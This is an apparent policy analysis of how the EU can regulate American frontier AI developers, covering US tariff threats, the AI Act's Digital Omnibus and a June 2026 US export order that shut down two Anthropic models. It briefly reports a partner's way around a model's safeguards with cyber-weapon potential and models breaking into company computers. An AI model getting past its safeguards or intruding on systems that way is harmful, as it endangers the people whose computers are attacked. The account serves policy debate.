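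The EU is in some ways better placed on AI than it was on aviation carbon. Almost every country with large airlines opposed the carbon rule, whereas only two states host frontier developers, and they are rivals. Most of the developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, while the airlines fought the carbon charge. If a model breaks into a company's computers, there is also an identifiable victim who can complain, which is not true of a tonne of carbon dioxide. But Washington cares far more about leadership in AI than it did about a charge of a few euros per plane ticket, so it may be willing to retaliate harder.

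### American pressure on European technology law

In February 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules hurt American companies, but the European Commission kept fining those companies.

| Date | Company and fine | Law | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple, €500 million; Meta, €200 million | Digital Markets Act | The White House called the fines extortion |
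| September 2025 | Google, €2.95 billion | Competition law | Trump threatened a trade investigation |
| December 2025 | X, €120 million | Digital Services Act | Visa bans on a former EU commissioner and four campaigners |
| July 2026 | Google, €890 million | Digital Markets Act | Trump announced a trade investigation and threatened tariffs |

The three fines under the Digital Markets Act total €1.59 billion, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), an article on a conservative website. The July fine of €890 million was small for Alphabet, Google's parent. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover exceeds €9 billion, which implies a turnover above €300 billion and a fine of less than 0.3%. The Act allows up to 10%. The Commission may have kept the fine low because it feared Washington, or because it thought the amount proportionate. It also ordered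 Google to change how it ranks its own services and what it lets app developers tell customers. A Chinese news report by 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, says Google had 60 days to comply or face further penalties.

Days before that fine, members of Congress had urged Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose practices unfairly burden American business (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). On 24 July, the day after the fine, Trump said he was launching an investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

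Four months later, the investigation had apparently not begun. Politico reported on 22 November that the US Trade Representative was still preparing to investigate the Digital Markets Act and other digital rules, according to SBS's Korean news report *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. On 28 November, a Townhall column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to open the investigation formally. The delay could mean that the threat was partly a bluff, or that officials wanted a stronger case.

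Other American tariffs on Europe have causes unrelated to technology rules. In November the US trade representative's office made findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The administration wanted new tariffs to replace those that the Supreme Court had struck down in February, according to *US ready to impose tariffs on China, EU and others* in The Straits Times. The Commission replied that any new tariffs had to respect the 15% ceiling in the 2025 trade agreement between the EU and the United States, according to *Κομισιόν* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. That ceiling limits American retaliation only if Washington keeps to the agreement. The Republicans' heavy losses in the November midterm elections did not remove the threat, because Trump can veto a bill that overturns his tariffs.

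The American complaint is about the EU's motives as well as lost money. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said that Google's fines alone exceeded 2% of the EU's budget, more than many member states contribute. Townhall quotes France's Europe minister describing one large fine on Google as "a new revenue stream". A regulator that profits from fines has a reason to impose them, and most of the largest platforms are American. This objection is weaker against the AI Act because its duties also bind France's Mistral, and the Commission's first requests for information went to Chinese companies as well.

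Smaller states have less protection against such pressure. SBS reports that the planned investigations could also cover South Korea and Australia. Washington had repeatedly warned during trade talks that it might open an investigation, and in November 2025 South Korea promised that its digital laws, including those on online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. If South Korea now raised the small fines in its AI law, American companies could cite that promise against it.

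### What the Digital Omnibus delayed, and why

The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed parts of the AI Act, which is the obvious evidence for the view that Europe has already given way, but they left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose and systemic-risk models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
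| Commission's powers to enforce them | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2026 |

Watermarks on AI-generated content are a less clear case. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the deadline moved from August to December 2026. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists machine-readable marks among the duties that began in August, so the extension probably applies only to some systems.

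The missing European standards are the best-documented cause of the delay. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) says implementation was "visibly off track" by late 2025, which led the Commission to propose the Omnibus that November. Taylor Wessing also cites unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. The duties for general-purpose models did not depend on these standards, which helps explain why those duties started on time.

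Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, among them the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in AI rules, including the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began the next month. By then the EU had begun to shift from regulation towards innovation, partly because critics feared that its rules would drive away investment and talent (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

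Manufacturers also influenced the final text. Negotiations broke down in April 2026 over the list of products already covered by EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists the AI Act and an aviation safety law as the laws to amend. The version in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds the EU's machinery law. This addition matters much more to a German machine-tool maker than to OpenAI.

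American pressure was probably not the main cause of the delay, because the Omnibus did not relax the duties that fall most heavily on American developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Trump's threat of 24 July came too late to affect the Omnibus, because the EU published the final text that same day. His earlier threats may have had some influence. Crum thinks they helped persuade the Commission to consider a pause, and American companies that sell high-risk systems also benefit from the extra time. But the missing standards and the demands of European industry would probably have caused the delay without American pressure.

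### Positions after the summer of 2026

The Commission moved from informal talks in July 2026 to planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, partly because of the break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July. Its October questions to them followed directly from those incidents, but it was due to gain its enforcement powers in August anyway.

In October Virkkunen said that the EU already had sufficient tools against AI systems that escape control and that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Her view of Europe's dependence on American models had already hardened in June. After Washington's order cut off European users of two Anthropic models, she said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", Xinhua's *EU official says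 Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported.

The incidents did not soften Washington's opposition to European technology fines. Trump made his tariff threat in the same month as the disclosures, and his officials were still preparing the trade investigation in November. But American complaints have mostly concerned platforms such as Google's search engine and X, not the safety duties in the AI Act. Washington may be willing to tolerate those duties, or it may have had no reason to object yet.

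OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's requests, but this is not clear evidence that their attitude has changed, since both had signed the Code a year before the incidents. Their attitude will be easier to judge if the Commission tells one of them to postpone a profitable model.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks such an order would fail. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he urged AI safety campaigners to stop using other countries' laws to influence American and Chinese developers. Schwab and colleagues wrote in August that the published record was not yet enough to settle his argument.

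Leicht thinks such rules have worked best when few politicians were watching, officials negotiated the details quietly, and companies built their compliance systems before serious opposition formed. He suggests this may explain the success of the GDPR, and he expects each later attempt to meet resistance sooner.

Bradford's theory gives a reason to doubt this, because none of her five conditions requires secrecy. Public attention alone does not defeat a rule. The EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001 despite loud American criticism, and it adopted the GDPR despite heavy corporate lobbying. The airline case is better evidence for Leicht, because it shows that a government ready to retaliate can defeat a rule. The EU had the market and the legal power, but it gave way once foreign governments threatened its exporters.

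Leicht's next claim, that AI now has politicians' full attention, is hard to dispute. He adds that Washington watches closely who gives orders to its technology companies. But attention can also increase support for regulation. Schwab and colleagues cite the British think tank Chatham House's argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if it can build on existing institutions. The break-ins of July 2026 were much smaller than the crisis Chatham House has in mind, but the AI Office already existed and used them to open its first major case.

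Leicht also expects Washington to defend American developers, even under a Democratic president, and the response to the platform fines supports him. However, a developer has to want that defence, and one that depends on European customers' trust might prefer to settle with the Commission rather than be associated with a trade war. Washington's interests can also differ from the companies', as when the June order forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

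Leicht concludes from these claims that enforcement is unrealistic once it becomes a real burden, because a developer that finds a duty "too annoying" can turn to the US administration and use its economic importance to Europe as leverage. He does not claim that the AI Act has failed. He says its problems apply least to its rules for general-purpose models, and he calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool". But he doubts that the resulting transparency improves much on California's SB 53.

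The EU's fines since 2025 show that it will punish American companies while Washington threatens retaliation, and that it will order them to change their products. Leicht is therefore too pessimistic about moderate sanctions. If companies find European fines even slightly credible, the AI Act also adds the threat of a much larger penalty than California's, which is at most $1 million. But the Commission has not yet ordered a developer to delay a frontier model or repeat a training run. For an order that expensive, the airline dispute is a closer precedent than the fine on Google, and it supports Leicht's pessimism.

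Leicht advises states without a frontier developer to work on how people use AI within their own borders. They could prepare for AI-assisted crime, protect workers' incomes and develop defensive technology. Campaigners have limited money and staff, and Leicht thinks they lose influence when they ask a government to use its leverage with Washington for a global cause. He also warns that American voters may reject safety rules that look European. Three American states have nonetheless approved laws that resemble the EU's, although California's passed only after legislators weakened it.

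Schwab and colleagues say that duties on a model's developers and duties on its users cannot easily replace each other, which is a reason not to choose only one kind. The EU has already written its law and hired its first inspectors, so dropping the duties on developers now would save less than never having adopted them. Leicht's advice is more convincing for a country like Chile, which has a much smaller market and no equivalent of the AI Office. Chile's few experts could spend years on a case against an American developer and gain nothing.

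In a later interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht went beyond better use of AI at home and proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. The blogger guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that these democracies first pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for access to American models.

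## What control of production and supply adds

States that build a frontier model together or pool their control of the supply chain are seeking control of production, which regulation from outside does not provide. The United States already has that control, and its record in 2026 gives some idea of what it would offer other states.

### Powers used and powers on paper

| Power of a producing state | American record by December 2026 | Nearest EU power |
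|---|---|---|
| License or halt a training run | No federal licensing law and no known order to halt a run | Require notice that a systemic-risk model is in development |
| Inspect a laboratory | Government testers examine models by agreement | Demand documents, and evaluate a model on the EU market |
| Act before release | Voluntary review since June 2026, plus informal requests | Ask questions |
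| Decide who abroad may use a model | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 | None, since the EU can restrict a model only in its own territory |

Washington could create the first two powers but for the most part has not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the government improvises by using export controls and labelling companies supply chain risks. An official who wanted to license training runs would probably need Congress to pass a law first.

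Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule placing the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control and sorting countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

Washington has gone further on releases. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a framework under which federal agencies could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though developers may decline, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI later that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI may have found that request hard to refuse, because Anthropic had just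 lost the right to serve foreign customers. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". That describes how models are released, but nothing comparable covers their training. China published its own rules for releasing models in 2023, according to Compliance Week.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company still restricted to selected customers. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from providing either model to any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, without a licence.

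Commerce calls this an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without the usual public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

The two sides disagreed about the reason, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the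 technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Commerce relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision fits the order poorly, because the order also covered Canadians and Danes.

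A deeper problem is that using a model may not count as an export at all. When a user in Toronto sends a question and gets an answer, the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

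Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

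These doubts did not delay the shutdown. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models late that same Friday because it could not separate out its foreign users. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Americans lost access along with everyone else. Businesses that used the models through cloud platforms also lost access, some in the middle of a task. The company's older models stayed available.

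| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce exempts trusted partners; approved American operators of critical infrastructure regain access |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Still limited to selected American organisations |

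The licence requirement lasted 18 days, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates Fable's return to 30 June, a day earlier than most accounts. Anthropic was still working to restore Fable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms after Fable's return (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

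Anthropic redeployed Fable with a new filter. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If that is accurate, the original danger was probably smaller than Sacks suggested.

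The order therefore reached the second of the four levels, a worldwide change to the product, whereas an EU order could have led to the same filter in Europe alone. Nothing suggests that Anthropic retrained the model or changed how it develops the next one. The order also came after release and rested on a flaw that another company had reported. In this case, control of production gave Washington speed and worldwide reach but little influence over development.

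The US order also lacked a procedure. Rasser complains that the United States has neither a standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models nor remedies proportionate to those risks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order followed no transparent process based on technical facts. The EU's steps, from a request for information to a recall, are closer to what both wanted, although the Commission has barely begun to use them.

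### Excluding a product that the economy needs

The June shutdown also showed how a recall would affect a model's customers. The Commission can order a frontier model off the European market, but European companies would then lose access to it. The more they rely on the model, the less its developer needs to fear such an order.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's breach does €5 billion of harm a year in Europe, and that European firms would lose €20 billion a year without its models. Excluding the models would cost Europe four times as much as tolerating the breach. If those firms could switch to a rival that supplied 90% of the value, exclusion would cost only €2 billion a year, and a threat to exclude the models would be believable.

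A regulator that would lose too much by closing its market to a developer can only fine it. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to defy the EU, the chance of punishment would then have to be more than three times as high to deter the developer.

In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, Virkkunen said that the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. This dependence makes foreign models hard to exclude, and security needs make it harder. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers will use capable models whatever the defenders' government decides. A regulator that removed a model as dangerous could leave banks and hospitals less able to find their own security weaknesses.

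Dependence on foreign AI weakens a state's threat to exclude a product more than its threat to fine the developer, because a fine leaves the product on sale. Several American companies sell comparable models, so the EU could exclude one of them for a few months, but it could hardly exclude all of them. The developers also depend on foreign customers, who bring in a growing share of their revenue.

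A producing state could also act first and cut off access to punish a regulator. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, replied in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him, since Americans also lost access to the models and Anthropic's dispute was with its own government. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the exemptions of 26 June let Washington restore access for some users and not others. A government that can choose who regains access can attach conditions, which could include softer enforcement of the AI Act.

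### ASML and the supply of chips

European governments could withhold chipmaking equipment in return. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the two producing states rely on foreign lithography and on factories in Taiwan.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so the Commission could not use this leverage without its consent. The United States also has influence, because the machines contain American technology and American export law claims authority over some foreign goods made with it. The best-known use of this leverage has served American policy. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019.

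Using ASML as leverage against the United States would be expensive. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel, and none of them develops the models that the EU wants to regulate. An embargo would first cost ASML its orders and the Netherlands tax revenue, then make chips scarcer everywhere, including in Europe. AI developers might not be affected for a year or more, because machines already in factories would keep working. Refusing to maintain those machines would work faster but do even more damage to friendly countries.

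Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", citing smuggled chips, gaps in enforcement and more efficient algorithms. This is less persuasive for ASML's machines, which are the size of a bus and harder to smuggle than chips. A better objection is that an embargo would harm a developer that tests its models carefully as much as one that does not, and no condition on a machine sold to Taiwan can specify how a company in San Francisco should isolate its tests.

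ASML could strengthen European AI regulation even if the Netherlands never restricted its exports. The US government might hesitate to answer a European AI fine with tariffs if it expected restrictions on chipmaking equipment in return. Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that such bottlenecks give states without frontier models a lasting asset and "some minimal mutual dependency". The deterrent already exists, so it takes no money or staff from the AI Office. But the other EU member states would have to persuade the Dutch to risk their most valuable company over a dispute about AI safety.

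### Building a frontier model

A state that built its own frontier model would become a producing state and could supervise training directly. The EU has taken a first step with its Frontier AI Initiative, which is meant to strengthen Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises a report for the initiative to which over 100 experts contributed. The experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive, called computing power and energy the most urgent priorities, and recommended ambitious targets for 2030. The announcement gives no budget and no date for a model.

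Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. The EU's separate InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and help start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Even five of them together would have fewer processors than Colossus 2, an American data centre with some 550,000. Europe would have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Virkkunen has said that taxpayers alone cannot pay for technological sovereignty.

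Leicht estimates that a joint project by Europe, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea would cost $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, equal to about 44% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. He thinks those countries could afford the project and calls it the only way to be certain of not falling behind. Yet he doubts any treasury would pay its share, because the project has no clear customers and would be exposed to pressure from voters and Washington.

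Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested the cheaper goal of building an open-weight model a few months behind the leaders. Leicht replied that building such a model independently would cost almost as much as building the best one. Copying the leaders would be cheaper, but it requires the access to their models that these countries fear losing. He also expected Washington to object, because everyone, including terrorists, would get each dangerous ability a few months after the American companies did.

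Leicht's doubts about funding are the most serious practical objection, but success would make regulation harder in another way, because a government that has spent billions on a developer has a reason to go easy on it. European developers already lobby for lighter rules, as the head of Mistral did in 2025. The Commission's experts want to remove barriers for European developers, including legal uncertainty about using copyrighted and personal data for training. Some of this would only clarify the law, but it could easily become an exemption. A national champion would also compete with the AI Office for the few engineers who understand frontier models.

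A domestic developer would help the regulator in other ways. Inspectors could learn from it, as European aviation inspectors learned from Airbus. It would also give European companies a better substitute if the Commission excluded an American model, which would make the threat of exclusion more credible. But the EU would still have no authority over how OpenAI trains its models, and would depend on its market power to influence that, as it does now.

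A model that matches last year's frontier might be enough for this purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski note that more efficient algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always build last year's model. Such a model would be good enough for much office and security work, but not for defending against attackers who use the newest systems.

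### Bargaining for access

Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for nearly every state that does not already do it, and recommend that these states negotiate for access instead. They want producing states to publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before imposing restrictions, exempt them where possible, and provide remedies when access fails. Existing agreements on the supply of energy and weapons serve as precedents. Negotiating such terms would require diplomats more than data centres, and states could in principle reach agreement within months.

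Leicht proposes a more commercial version, in which a country helps an AI company build a large data centre in exchange for access to the company's models on the same terms as American customers. He thinks the country should offer about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years to make the deal attractive. He expects technology companies to pay for most of it, so the host would mainly have to provide land and electricity and deal with local opposition.

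One view is that states should sign agreements with AI companies rather than with Washington, because a company with a contract abroad would have a reason to lobby its own government against new restrictions. Britain's technology agreement with the United States included data centres. In December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI backed away from its part of the plan, citing copyright and energy prices.

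One objection is that a company cannot promise access that its government may forbid. When Reed pressed Leicht on this, he replied that Fable's shutdown had not violated equal access, because nobody in America could use the model either. He is right, but this means his guarantee would not have preserved European hospitals' access in June. Leicht intends it for cases in which Washington lets American companies use a model but denies it to their foreign competitors. For models as sensitive as Mythos, he accepts that governments would also have to agree on security standards, including limits on ties with China.

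Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States stopped degrading its civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances about a service one state controls are never fully credible, and they suspect the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models.

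They therefore combine the guarantee with a fallback that any state can hold itself, which is stored copies of open-weight models and computers to run them. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and advise governments to rehearse switching to it regularly. Such a fallback would also make it less painful for a regulator to exclude a frontier model.

A guarantee could strengthen regulation more directly if it covered testing as well as use. To avoid another wait like ENISA's for Mythos, a standing agreement could give the AI Office access to new models before their release, with the depth of access and Washington's permission settled in advance. But the EU would have to offer something in return, and American negotiators could ask for concessions on the European laws they already dislike. If the Commission promised not to impose fines in exchange for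 early access, it would learn more about the models but lose some of its power to act on what it found.
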